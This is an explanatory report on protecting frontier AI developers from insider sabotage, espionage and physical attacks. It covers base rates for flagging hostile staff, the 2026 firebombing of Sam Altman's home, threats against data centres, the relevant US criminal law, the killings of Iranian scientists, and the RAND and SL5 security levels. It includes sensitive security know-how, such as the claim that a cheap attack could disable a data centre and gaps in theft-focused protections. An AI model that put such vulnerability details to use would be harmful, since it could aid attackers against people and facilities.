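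Separation of duties divides a process so that no one person controls all of it. For example, the engineer who changes the training code should not also administer the logs or decide whether a strange result deserves an investigation. Otherwise he could explain away his own damage. This is hardest in small teams, where only two or three people may understand a system well enough to do any of these jobs.

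Tamper-resistant logs, which the people they record cannot alter, may deter an insider who knows about them and cares about being caught, though they don't block anything. Storing them is fairly cheap, but someone has to read them, as the 19 months Ding went undetected show. Researchers who feel watched may also write down less of what they think.

Staff training mostly helps loyal employees recognise when an outsider is targeting them. OpenAI's sessions include a story about a spy who brings a child to a playground to befriend an employee, and warnings about agents who offer sex or romance. The company tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office and to wipe whiteboards in case cleaners are spying. Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings. Training takes little time and may lead staff to report suspicious approaches early, but it won't stop an employee who has already decided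 to help an adversary. Too much of it could also make staff suspicious of cleaners and each other.

Published security levels for AI developers combine such controls and make them stricter as the expected attacker gets stronger.

### Looking for five people among 5,000

Companies can also try to detect hostile insiders by their behaviour, for instance with software that flags odd working hours or unusual searches. As with faults in a training run, innocent cases vastly outnumber hostile ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 of a company's 5,000 staff are hostile, and that a test catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

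| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Loyal | about 50 | about 4,945 | 4,995 |

Only 4 of the 54 people flagged, about 7%, are hostile. For half of the people flagged to be hostile, the test could wrongly flag no more than about one loyal employee in 1,250. If the company repeats the test every month and the errors fall on people at random, the number of loyal employees wrongly flagged at least once will rise from 50 to about 570 over a year.

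Real tests can wrongly flag far more than 1% of innocent employees. In 2003 the US National Research Council made a similar calculation for lie detectors, using a hypothetical 10,000 employees of whom 10 were spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also flag about 1,600 innocent employees.

Nobody outside the companies knows how many hostile insiders there are, and the companies may not know either. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, is 90% certain that spies have already infiltrated the big AI laboratories, according to NDTV's *Sex, Spies and Silicon Valley*. Randy Watt, whose consulting firm carries out threat assessments, told the Journal that catching one person means "there are half a dozen out there". Both claims are opinions, and even if Watt were right, most employees flagged by the test in the table would still be loyal.

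A flag can justify a closer look at the relevant logs but not dismissal, and the reviewer should preferably be someone who won't tell the employee's manager. The test also misses one of the five, so a clean result doesn't justify relaxing the other controls.

### The dispute over foreign staff

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ many foreign nationals, and much of the world's leading AI talent comes from China. Several officials in the Trump administration consider employing Chinese nationals a security weakness and allege that some share secrets with Beijing. Their case involves coercion as well as divided loyalty. China's intelligence law requires citizens to cooperate with its intelligence services, and the authorities can pressure relatives who still live there. An employee who dislikes the Chinese government but has family in China might therefore be easier for it to coerce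 than a colleague with no family there.

Critics reply that this treats people as suspects because of where they were born, and American law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin. They often cite the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that began in 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and related offences. Several cases against academics failed. The department ended the programme in 2022, denying that it was biased but acknowledging that it had created a harmful perception of bias. In a survey of about 1,300 Chinese American scientists that Yu Xie and colleagues published in 2023, 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers.

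Losing researchers from China could do more damage than most spies do. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of the top AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, and 37% in the United States. If American companies turned the Chinese-educated researchers away, some would presumably work for Chinese companies instead.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 of the 5,000 employees are foreign nationals and that three of the five hostile insiders are among them. A foreign national is then six times as likely to be hostile as a citizen. Excluding all foreign nationals would remove three hostile employees and 997 loyal ones, and leave the other two hostile employees in place.

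An official could object that the calculation leaves out how much damage one insider could do. If one person working for a state could ruin a frontier training run, a government might accept a large loss of talent to prevent it. That argument is stronger for the few jobs with access to model weights or training controls than for a whole company. Even in those jobs, citizenship is a poor guide to who will work for a foreign state. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, an American citizen who had worked at Twitter, of acting as an agent for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he was paid hundreds of thousands of dollars for passing on information about the kingdom's critics.

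A rule limited to people on visas would have missed both recent cases. US export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export to the employee's country, but they exempt permanent residents. Ding became a permanent resident before he started copying files, and Alfozan did before joining OpenAI. Access limits on everyone in a sensitive job would have covered both, and employers would not have had to guess whose loyalties were divided.

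Exclusion may also discourage the reports that a security team most needs. An employee is unlikely to report that an intelligence officer visited his parents if he expects to lose his job or visa as a result. A company that promised help instead would learn about more of these approaches, though it might still have to move the employee to less sensitive work temporarily.

### Keeping monitoring away from whistleblowers

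An employee preparing to report dangerous conduct may search for documents from other projects, copy them and contact people outside the company. Monitoring software could flag this as theft, giving a company that wanted to silence the employee a plausible excuse.

Both concerns arose in the case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He said in 2024 that he had warned the board about weak protection against foreign theft, and that a human-resources employee had told him it was racist to worry about Chinese espionage. OpenAI dismissed him that April, by his account over a document he had shared with outside researchers. The company denied that his warning was the reason. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, which is a good reason to have someone independent of management review such dismissals.

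A 2016 federal statute protects employees who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. Since January 2026, California has also protected certain employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks. Neither law helps employees much if their company's security team can read their reports before the regulator does.

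Companies could exclude messages to regulators and lawyers from routine monitoring, though a spy might try to use the exemption to avoid detection. They could also apply their own controls to the people doing the monitoring. Each search of an employee's messages would need a written reason and a second person's approval, and would go into a log that the security team cannot alter.

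## Attacks and threats against AI staff and data centre sites

In 2026 American police investigated a firebombing, an explosion, two shootings and dozens of threats that were, or may have been, connected to AI or data centres. They identified some suspects within hours but did not identify others.

### The firebomb at Sam Altman's home

At about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring San Francisco houses belonging to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It started a fire on top of a driveway gate but injured nobody. At about 5 a.m. a man carrying kerosene hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair. Security staff said he told them he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at the scene.

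*Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026) sets out the FBI's evidence. Surveillance video appears to show the same man at both places. Police found Moreno-Gama carrying a document with his name under the title, a statement that he had "killed /attempted to kill" Altman, and the names and addresses of AI executives and investors. He apparently emailed a similar version to people at his former college that day.

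California prosecutors charged him with two counts of attempted murder and several arson and explosives offences. The second attempted murder count concerns a security guard at Altman's home, according to Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026). SF District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) also alleges that he travelled with a knife, a gun, ammunition and a list of targets. The state charges carry 19 years to life in prison, and he pleaded not guilty to them on 5 May, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). He also faces two federal charges.

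Moreno-Gama's lawyers say he was suffering from acute psychosis. At a bail hearing in May, they told the court that he had no criminal record and had started seeing a psychiatrist in February. The prosecutor replied that Moreno-Gama had planned for weeks, rented a car, obtained a gun and driven from Texas. Judge Kenneth Wine accepted that Moreno-Gama might be seriously ill but kept him in custody as a danger to the public, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home*. In July, the court scheduled his preliminary hearing, at which a judge decides whether the evidence justifies a trial, for 19 August. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) adds that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which lets some defendants get treatment instead of going to trial, but that his lawyers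 were not asking for it.

Both descriptions of him could be true, since a psychotic person can plan a long journey. To convict him of attempted murder, prosecutors must prove he intended to kill. If he wrote the document, it is strong evidence of that intent, though his lawyers could argue that his illness affected what he meant by it.

Police have also looked for a possible accomplice. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that an unidentified young woman phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel on 8 April to request a late checkout for him. The call is a reason to interview her, but a friend who knew nothing about an attack could also have made it.

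Early on 12 April, two days after the firebomb, someone fired a shot from a moving vehicle outside Altman's home. Police arrested two people on suspicion of negligent discharge of a firearm, according to The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing*. That offence doesn't require intent to hit a person or a house, so the arrests are poor evidence of a second attack on Altman. The timing made the two incidents look connected, and a count of attacks on AI leaders could easily include both.

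### An explosion in Mesa and shots in Indianapolis

On 21 June an explosion and fire caused $150,000 of damage at an electricity substation in Mesa, Arizona, that serves data centres. Prosecutors say that Xander McLendon, 23, broke in, tried to install an explosive device, burned himself and called the emergency services. A grand jury indicted him in October on five felony charges, including arson, burglary and weapons misconduct. KJZZ's *AZ man faces 5 felony charges* says that he is in custody on a $1 million bond and first appeared before a judge on 13 November. The court has set his trial for 10 March 2027. KJZZ gives no motive, so it isn't clear whether he objected to AI, the data centres or something else.

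In early April, someone fired at the Indianapolis home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor who had expressed support less than a week earlier for a $500 million data centre in his district. Fortune (2026) says the shooting appears to have been politically motivated. Gibson was not on the commission that had approved the site's rezoning by six votes to two on 1 April, and had only endorsed its decision. He is neither an AI researcher nor an employee of the developer, but developers need local politicians who are willing to support such projects in public.

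### Bomb threats and online threats

On 12 October CNN published a review of more than 100 police reports from the previous year about threats and disputes involving data centres. About 70 concerned alleged threats, intimidation or planned attacks, according to ynet's *האמריקאים יוצאים נגד ה-AI*, an Israeli summary of the review. The rest covered matters such as street protests, confrontations with data centre staff and requests for patrols near officials' homes. The threats rarely led to violence, though the Indianapolis shooting was one of the few exceptions. Police still spent hundreds of hours dealing with the threats.

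More than ten were bomb threats at building sites. On 22 April, workers fled an Amazon site in Manassas, Virginia, because of a handwritten note claiming that pipe bombs would explode within half an hour. Police searched with dogs and found no bombs. The same month, thousands of workers left a site in Eagle Mountain, Utah, because of a note in a portable toilet, and another threat followed a month later. World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper that also summarised the review, reported that police had found no suspects in the bomb threats in Iowa, Maryland, Utah or Virginia.

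Police had more success with people who made threats online. During a dispute over a proposed data centre in Troy, Illinois, a 33-year-old businessman suggested on Facebook that people should start shooting those involved. Police arrested him the same day. He faces charges of intimidation and harassment, and says people have taken his words out of context. Police in Bell County, Texas, arrested a man who had commented "we can always kill them", and prosecutors in Utah charged someone over messages threatening to shoot officials in the face.

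### The chance of being identified

The Moreno-Gama and McLendon cases are limited evidence that attackers will almost certainly be arrested, because neither tested investigators' ability to find someone who was hiding. Moreno-Gama is accused of carrying a signed confession to a second crime scene, and McLendon called for help himself. In both cases the suspect's own behaviour accounted for most of *a*, the chance of identification in the simple model of when an attack is worthwhile for the attacker.

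The bomb threats suggest a much lower chance of identifying people who stay anonymous. If each of the ten threats had a 26% chance of producing a suspect, all ten would go unsolved only about one time in 20, so the real chance was probably below 26%. This assumes the threats were independent. If five people made all ten, the same reasoning only suggests a chance below about 45%. Police also try harder to solve a bombing than a hoax, so an anonymous bomber would probably have a higher chance of being identified than the people who left the notes.

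Serious attacks can go unsolved too. In 2013 gunmen hit 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, causing more than $15 million of damage, and prosecutors have never charged anyone. American police clear roughly a quarter of reported arsons, usually by making an arrest. That figure is only a rough guide, because most arsons attract far less attention than an attack on OpenAI would.

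Investigators often depend on someone who knows the suspect. Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematician who opposed industrial technology, killed three people and injured 23 with bombs between 1978 and 1995. His victims included computer scientists and geneticists. The FBI failed to identify him for 17 years, until his brother recognised the ideas and phrasing in his published manifesto.

Tips can also prevent attacks. In 2021 the FBI arrested Seth Pendley, a Texan who planned to bomb an Amazon data centre in Virginia, after someone reported his online posts. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to ten years in prison. Data Center Frontier's *Foiled Plot to Attack Amazon Reflects Changing Nature of Data Center Threats* (2021) noted that data centres were among the best-protected buildings in the world, but Pendley's arrest didn't depend on the building's defences.

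### What American criminal law covers

No American statute deals specifically with attacks on AI companies, so prosecutors use general laws. These are the main federal ones.

| Federal law | What prosecutors must prove | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Arson and explosives, 18 U.S.C. § 844(i) | Malicious damage by fire or explosive, or an attempt, to property used in interstate commerce | 5 to 20 years, longer if someone is hurt |
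| Unregistered weapons, 26 U.S.C. § 5861(d) | Possession of an unregistered firearm, which includes incendiary devices | Up to 10 years |
| Energy facilities, 18 U.S.C. § 1366 | Knowing and wilful damage above $100,000, or significant disruption, or an attempt | Up to 20 years |
| National-defence sabotage, 18 U.S.C. § 2155 | Damage to defence material, premises or utilities, with intent to obstruct national defence | Up to 20 years |
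| Computer damage, 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(5)(A) | Intentional, unauthorised damage to a computer through code or commands | Usually up to 10 years for a first offence |
| Bomb threats, 18 U.S.C. § 844(e) | A wilful threat, or a malicious hoax, about fire or explosives | Up to 10 years |

Moreno-Gama's federal charges come from the first two rows. In Jones v. United States (2000), the Supreme Court decided that the federal arson law doesn't cover an owner-occupied house that isn't used for business. The arson charge therefore fits OpenAI's headquarters more easily than Altman's houses. The only fire was at the houses, but prosecutors can still rely on the alleged attempt to burn the headquarters. California's attempted-murder law has no such limit and carries a heavier penalty.

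The damage in Mesa exceeded the energy law's $100,000 threshold, but McLendon was indicted under Arizona law. The energy law protects facilities that produce, store or distribute electricity or fuel, so it would cover a substation but not necessarily the data centre next to it.

The sabotage statute covers an attack on a training facility only if the attacker intended to obstruct national defence. A man who burns a data centre because he thinks it uses too much water has no such intent. A foreign agent might, if the site did military work and he knew it. A related law, 18 U.S.C. § 2153, allows up to 30 years in prison for sabotage of war material during a war or declared national emergency. Covert interference with a training run would fit the computer-damage law better than either statute, but that law carries a lower penalty than arson even though the loss could be much larger.

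Free speech protections limit prosecutions for threats. In Counterman v. Colorado (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must show that a defendant at least consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take his words as a threat of violence. A note announcing bombs within half an hour easily meets that test. A Facebook comment about what would stop a data centre is harder to judge, and the man in Troy could argue that he was exaggerating or predicting.

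Federal law defines domestic terrorism but does not make it a separate crime. The definition covers acts dangerous to human life that appear intended to intimidate or coerce civilians, or to influence a government by intimidation or coercion. In *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026), the district's chief federal prosecutor, Craig Missakian, said his office would treat the attack on Altman as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy or coerce officials. This condition matters because frightening a company into abandoning its research is not the same as coercing a government.

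A terrorism label can still affect a prison sentence, because federal guidelines recommend a much longer one when a listed crime was calculated to influence a government's conduct or retaliate against it. Jessica Reznicek, who damaged the Dakota Access oil pipeline as a protest, pleaded guilty to conspiring to damage an energy facility. The terrorism adjustment raised her recommended sentence from three or four years to more than 17, and in 2021 the judge sentenced her to eight years. She argued on appeal that she had targeted a private company. The appeals court upheld her sentence without ruling on that argument, because the judge had said she would have imposed eight years anyway. Someone who attacked an AI company could also argue that the target was private.

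### Whether punishment deters these attackers

Criminologists generally find that the chance of being caught deters crime more than the length of the sentence. Daniel Nagin reached that conclusion in a widely cited 2013 review, and the US National Research Council agreed the next year that lengthening already long sentences has at best a modest effect. One reason is that most offenders heavily discount the distant future, so extending a sentence from nineteen years to twenty adds little deterrence.

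David Lee and Justin McCrary tested whether more severe punishment deters crime by studying young offenders in Florida as they turned 18, when the courts start to punish them as adults. Expected sentences rose sharply at 18, but offending hardly fell. Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky studied the effect of more certain punishment, in a setting closer to the problem of protecting particular buildings. After terrorists bombed a Jewish centre in Buenos Aires in 1994, police guarded Jewish and Muslim institutions around the clock. Car thefts fell by about 75% on the guarded blocks but hardly at all a block or two away, so the police evidently deterred thieves only where thieves could see them.

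These studies are about ordinary criminals, such as car thieves, who want to stay free, while a political attacker may want publicity. Gary LaFree, Laura Dugan and Raven Korte examined six British measures against republican violence in Northern Ireland. They found that only one, a large military operation in 1972, was followed by fewer attacks than expected, and several others were followed by more. Harsh measures that also hit innocent people can win sympathy for the attackers, which is one reason to be cautious about treating a popular grievance as terrorism.

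Longer sentences would probably have made little difference in San Francisco, where the maximum was already life. The document Moreno-Gama allegedly carried said he had to "lead by example", which suggests its author expected people to know who he was. If Moreno-Gama was psychotic, he may not have weighed the consequences as people ordinarily do.

The people who left anonymous bomb threats are easier to deter. They hid their identities, presumably because they feared being caught. If police solved several of these cases and publicised the arrests, others might be deterred. Raising the maximum sentence for a hoax from ten years to 20 would have much less effect while nobody is being convicted.

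### Protecting employees

Many large American companies increased protection for their leaders after a gunman killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, in December 2024. Altman had a guard at home, and security staff confronted the intruder at OpenAI's headquarters before he could get in. The San Francisco court has ordered Moreno-Gama to stay away from Altman, OpenAI and other AI executives if he is released, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*.

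Companies can't guard every employee's home around the clock. Staffing a single guard post day and night takes more than four full-time guards, so protecting the homes of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees would have required about 19,000 guards. Companies therefore reserve personal guards for a few executives and give everyone else security advice.

OpenAI's warning against wearing its logo in public concerns physical threats as well as spying. In November 2025 the company locked down its San Francisco offices after an activist allegedly threatened to harm its staff. Wired reported that it told employees to remove their badges when they left and to avoid clothes with the logo. These precautions take little effort and make it harder for a stranger to identify an employee in the street. They don't help someone whose home address is already on a list, and the document found on Moreno-Gama purported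 to list such addresses.

Companies can help employees remove their addresses from websites that sell personal data, and California now lets residents ask all registered data brokers to delete their records through a single request. Property records and old copies may remain. Staff also need an easy way to report threatening messages, and someone has to compare the reports, because three employees may each dismiss a message that would look alarming beside the other two.

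Data centre operators are also taking more precautions. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* reports that the FBI has increased its contact with them, that demand for security services has risen and that some sites use robot dogs. But local police usually arrive first in an emergency. In Police1's *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*, a former police and national security official complains that developers discuss jobs, tax and water with a community without asking its police chief what officers would need. In his example, a threat coincides with an unexplained outage, and police, firefighters and engineers all want access to the site at once. They would need to know in advance who could authorise it.

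Local officials get much less protection than executives. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes threats against local officials across the country. Minneapolis councillor Michael Rainville wrote to his constituents in August asking people to stop threatening him and his family.

### The category of anti-technology extremism

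Several American agencies now warn of extremists motivated by opposition to technology. A Colorado bulletin in April said that anti-technology narratives appealed to anarchists, environmental extremists and white supremacists, and gave opposing movements a common goal. A California memo in June said that grievances about AI were mobilising a wide range of potential attackers. The argument for treating them as a separate category is that specialists in the far left or the far right could each miss somebody who belongs to neither. Kaczynski, whose admirers now include environmental radicals and neo-Nazis, is the obvious example.

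An alleged plot in June shows the appeal and the limits of "anti-technology" as a category. Prosecutors have charged five people with conspiring to murder spectators at a martial-arts event at the White House. The Miami Herald reports that one suspect had joined an online group that complained about government corruption, the Jeffrey Epstein files and data centres using up communities' water. These complaints don't fit a conventional political label, but "anti-technology" describes only the last. The investigation started when the suspect's mother told police that he had stockpiled weapons, a warning that would have been just as urgent whatever he thought about data centres.

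The main objection to the category is that it can easily include lawful protest. In a September CNN poll, nearly nine in ten Americans said they were more concerned than excited about the growing number of data centres, so police can't use that concern to identify the few people who are dangerous.

The Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, which shares information among police forces around Philadelphia, reported with "medium confidence" that data centres in the region could face physical or cyber threats, but it had no specific information about plans to attack any of them (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Part of its evidence came from a local anti-capitalist blog. Users there and elsewhere had talked of burning data centres down or visiting them with explosives, which police have good reason to examine. But the report also noted ordinary criticism of data centres' effects on the economy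 and the environment. Including both in one report is a weakness, because officers may start to treat the criticism as a warning sign.

In 2017 the FBI warned of "Black Identity Extremists", a term that critics said grouped a few violent individuals with people protesting against police brutality. The FBI later stopped using the term. American police can watch a public meeting or read a public website without a warrant, so a new threat category can expand monitoring considerably before a court considers it.

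Moreno-Gama's posts suggest that such monitoring might find little. Over two years he wrote about 34 messages on an online forum run by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. PauseAI says that none explicitly called for violence and that it had flagged one as ambiguous. It condemned the attack, as did the Future of Life Institute, another organisation that warns about AI.

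Monitoring could also cause police to lose some of their best sources. Members of a protest group are well placed to notice when somebody starts talking seriously about weapons, but they have less reason to report him if they expect police to open files on all of them. Police can instead concentrate on threats, purchases of explosives and visits to a target's home, which matter whatever the suspect believes. An agency that keeps the category could limit it to people who use violence or prepare to use it, though officers would still have to apply that definition carefully.

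### Iran's nuclear scientists

Governments have killed scientists to delay a rival's programme, and the killings in Iran are the best-documented recent case. Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers in Tehran killed four men whom Iran or outside observers linked to its nuclear programme: Masoud Ali-Mohammadi, Majid Shahriari, Darioush Rezaeinejad and Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan. A fifth, Fereydoon Abbasi, survived a bombing in November 2010. Iran blamed Israel and the United States. The United States denied involvement, and Israel neither confirmed nor denied it.

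Iran's investigations were unreliable. In 2012 it hanged Majid Jamali Fashi, who had confessed to killing Ali-Mohammadi for Israel's intelligence service, Mossad. The same year, state television broadcast confessions by several other people, including Maziar Ebrahimi. Iran eventually released Ebrahimi, and in 2019 he told the BBC that interrogators had tortured him into confessing to murders he knew nothing about. Outside experts mostly agree that Israel was behind the killings, for better reasons than these confessions.

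Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's earlier work on nuclear weapons, was shot dead in November 2020. Iran again blamed Israel, which again did not claim responsibility. In June 2025 Israel openly killed nuclear scientists during its air attack on Iran, at least 14 of them according to its ambassador to France. The dead included Abbasi, who had survived an attack in 2010. By then Israel was at war with Iran and had less to gain from denying its role.

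Iran continued its nuclear programme after the earlier killings. Within days of Fakhrizadeh's death, its parliament passed a law requiring higher uranium enrichment and less access for international inspectors, and Iran began enriching to 20% in January 2021. Iran probably also retaliated abroad. In February 2012, bombers targeted Israeli diplomats in India and Georgia. Israel blamed Iran, which denied involvement.

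The killings may nevertheless have frightened individual scientists. The Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman reported in 2018 that some had asked to move to civilian work. He relied heavily on Israeli intelligence officials, who had an interest in saying that their operations worked. Nobody outside Iran can easily measure how much the killings set back the programme, because sanctions, diplomacy and sabotage such as Stuxnet also slowed it.

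Frontier AI projects also depend on scarce specialists, so a government hoping to delay a rival's project might find this precedent attractive. But most leading AI researchers work for private companies, publish some of their methods and move between employers, so killing one would remove less knowledge than killing somebody in a small, secret weapons programme. Most also live in the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons and could retaliate much more severely than Iran could in 2010.

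No government has acknowledged killing anyone for working on frontier AI, and no court or public investigation has confirmed such a killing. But the risk of American retaliation does not fully protect AI staff. In March 2025 a New York jury convicted two men of plotting to murder Masih Alinejad, an Iranian-American journalist living in Brooklyn. Prosecutors said that Iran's Revolutionary Guard had promised $500,000 for her death and worked through an Eastern European criminal gang. Iran had denied trying to harm her. Police caught the hired gunman with a rifle near her home, but the Iranian officials whom prosecutors accuse of ordering the murder remain at large.

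## Security measures that make sabotage fail or cost less

Threats of prison or sanctions do little to deter people beyond their reach, such as the Iranian officials accused of trying to have Masih Alinejad murdered. Deterrence by denial, which discourages attacks by making them likely to fail, doesn't depend on catching the attackers. But the best-known security scale for AI developers, from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, addresses theft, so only part of it helps against sabotage.

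### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, proposed a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level corresponds to an attacker that a system at that level should withstand.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
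| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies, in routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The top state agencies, in their highest-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal model weights and, with the experts' help, scored how feasible each was for each kind of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). It then assigned each defence to the lowest security level whose attacker scored above 1 on the method the defence was meant to stop. Eight methods scored 1 for the three weakest kinds of attacker and higher only for state agencies, so a developer aiming for security level 3 (SL3) could ignore them.

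The experts agreed much more about amateurs and criminals than about state agencies, so the top two levels are less certain. RAND also warned that its scores might be too low. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the most ambitious state operations they knew of had never become public.

### Which protections against theft also stop sabotage

RAND considered only the theft, copying or imitation of weights. It explicitly left out integrity (whether anyone has altered the model) and availability (whether the model works when its owner needs it). It also left out poisoned training data. It lists armed break-ins and military takeovers, but only as ways of reaching the weights.

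Many defences against the theft of model weights also help against sabotage, because a saboteur often has to get in the same way as a thief. Isolated networks, strict limits on what software can run, background checks and two-person approval obstruct both. Other defences are nearly useless against sabotage. Encryption stops a thief from reading a file but doesn't stop anyone from deleting it. RAND thought weights were easier to protect than most secrets partly because the files are so large that moving them out is slow and noticeable, but a saboteur doesn't need to move them.

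To prevent theft, a developer should keep few copies of its model weights. RAND's list of theft methods includes finding an extra copy in a less secure place. To survive sabotage, though, the developer needs at least one copy far away. It can encrypt that copy and store the key separately, but then it has to protect the key from destruction too.

### Work on the fifth level in 2025 and 2026

In a May talk titled *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 or moving to SL3, that a few might have started on parts of SL4, and that some were much further behind. The estimate is informal because companies don't publish this information, but she knew the field well as co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that includes security staff from the developers.

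Thiergart thought sabotage would matter even if China caught up and no longer needed to steal American models. Once AI systems do much of the research behind their successors, a short delay could leave a developer permanently behind. She acknowledged that nobody knows how long the delay would have to be.

In March 2026 the task force published a first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), which is meant to protect integrity and availability as well as secrecy. The goal is that by 2028 or 2029 developers will be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft covers only what a developer must plan years ahead, such as buildings and chips. Its building rules come from the US government's rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, and how many apply depends on whether the developer is worried about theft alone or about sabotage as well.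 So two sites could apparently both claim SL5 with quite different protection against sabotage.

The draft also requires each group of machines with direct access to the weights to stay in a single facility, and it limits how fast data can leave. Thiergart and colleagues admit that these requirements might rule out training one model across several sites. As a speculative alternative, they suggest carrying updates between sites once a day on encrypted drives. Unless something like that works, rules meant to prevent theft would keep the whole training run in one place, where a single strike could stop it.

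RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposed SL5 sites that a developer could build now with proven technology. These sites would only run finished models, using fixed software and very few outside connections. Training needs frequent code changes and large amounts of outside data, so the proposal doesn't show that anyone could train a frontier model at SL5. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapted the five levels to research ideas, again to stop them from leaking. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the original RAND report's lead author, proposed a national effort to reach the top level.

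Official standards are at an early stage. IAPS found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, held a workshop in July whose programme lists talks on a general framework, a RAND standard for SL3 and the SL5 draft. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends adapting a proven general standard until one for AI is ready. Bloomberg Government reported in April that data centre owners mostly set their own requirements and that the Trump administration had not indicated that it wanted new ones.

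### The Gladstone AI report

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), by the founders of the consultancy Gladstone AI, is the most detailed public account of how vulnerable American AI data centres are to sabotage. It points out that RAND's recommendations don't cover attacks meant to disable computing equipment. Their year-long investigation included interviews with more than 100 people, among them former special forces soldiers, intelligence professionals, AI researchers and data centre executives. In November 2024 they toured a working AI data centre with some of the former soldiers and intelligence professionals.

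One of the former soldiers judged that an attack costing tens of thousands of dollars could disable a $2 billion site. The site's head of security expected repairs to take at least six months and perhaps a year. Harris and Harris write that simple, cheap additions would stop the least expensive versions of the attack. They found that some replacement parts had waiting lists of several years and many came from China, which might delay deliveries in a crisis.

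Another interviewee, a security expert who works with frontier developers, thought that reaching SL4 would take at least 18 months to two years and that SL5 would almost certainly require new buildings. Intelligence officials warned that criminals and terrorists sometimes have state training or support, so a site built to withstand only ordinary criminals might not stop them.

Harris and Harris recommend that developers have people with experience of attacking such sites test new designs before construction. They accept that no site can be impenetrable, but want attacks to be difficult enough that anyone who succeeds can be identified, which would make a threat of retaliation credible. In the simple model of when an attack is worthwhile, such defences would lower *s*, the chance of success, and also raise *a*, the chance of identification. This seems right for some attacks, since a large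 operation leaves more evidence than a small one, but it wouldn't apply to an insider who needs only a password.

Most of the sources are anonymous, and Harris and Harris blacked out many passages and randomised the length of the gaps. The secrecy is reasonable, because the missing details could help an attacker and the sources could lose their jobs, but it means readers can't tell how many interviewees supported a claim or whether any disagreed. The repair estimate came from one person at one site. People who have spent their careers attacking buildings can probably judge whether a site is vulnerable, but not necessarily whether a foreign government would risk attacking it.

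The findings therefore deserve different amounts of trust. Buyers and manufacturers can check the waiting lists for parts. The claim that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier developer is much harder to check, though Harris and Harris cite some public cases of Chinese spying. They told Perrigo (*Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*) that an unredacted version of their report had circulated in the White House, so officials may have seen evidence that the public hasn't.

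The repair estimate fits Amazon's experience in the Gulf, where the company still couldn't recover some data more than six months after the Iranian strikes. Repairs outside a war zone might be faster.

### Saving the run and saving the capacity to train

A developer can lose completed work or the machines it needs to do more. For illustration, suppose a site has 100,000 chips and computing time costs $2 per chip per hour, so each hour of the site's computing time is worth $200,000.

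| Loss (invented figures) | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Work since the last checkpoint | 1 | $200,000 |
| A day's pause to investigate | 24 | $4.8 million |
| Three weeks of work that someone secretly corrupted | 504 | $100.8 million |
| A 60-day run with no surviving checkpoint | 1,440 | $288 million |
| The site itself, for six months | 4,380 | $876 million |

Copying checkpoints to another site is cheap and cuts the $288 million loss to $200,000, but it does not reduce the $876 million. If the developer could rent 50,000 chips elsewhere, it could finish the run at roughly half the speed, assuming its software worked on the smaller cluster.

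In the three-week example, a developer that deleted every checkpoint older than two weeks would have only corrupted copies left.

FAI notes that the value of lost computing time also complicates decisions about containing an attack and recovering from it. Stopping the machines for a day over a suspected intrusion wastes $4.8 million if it turns out to be a false alarm, so there will be pressure to keep them running.

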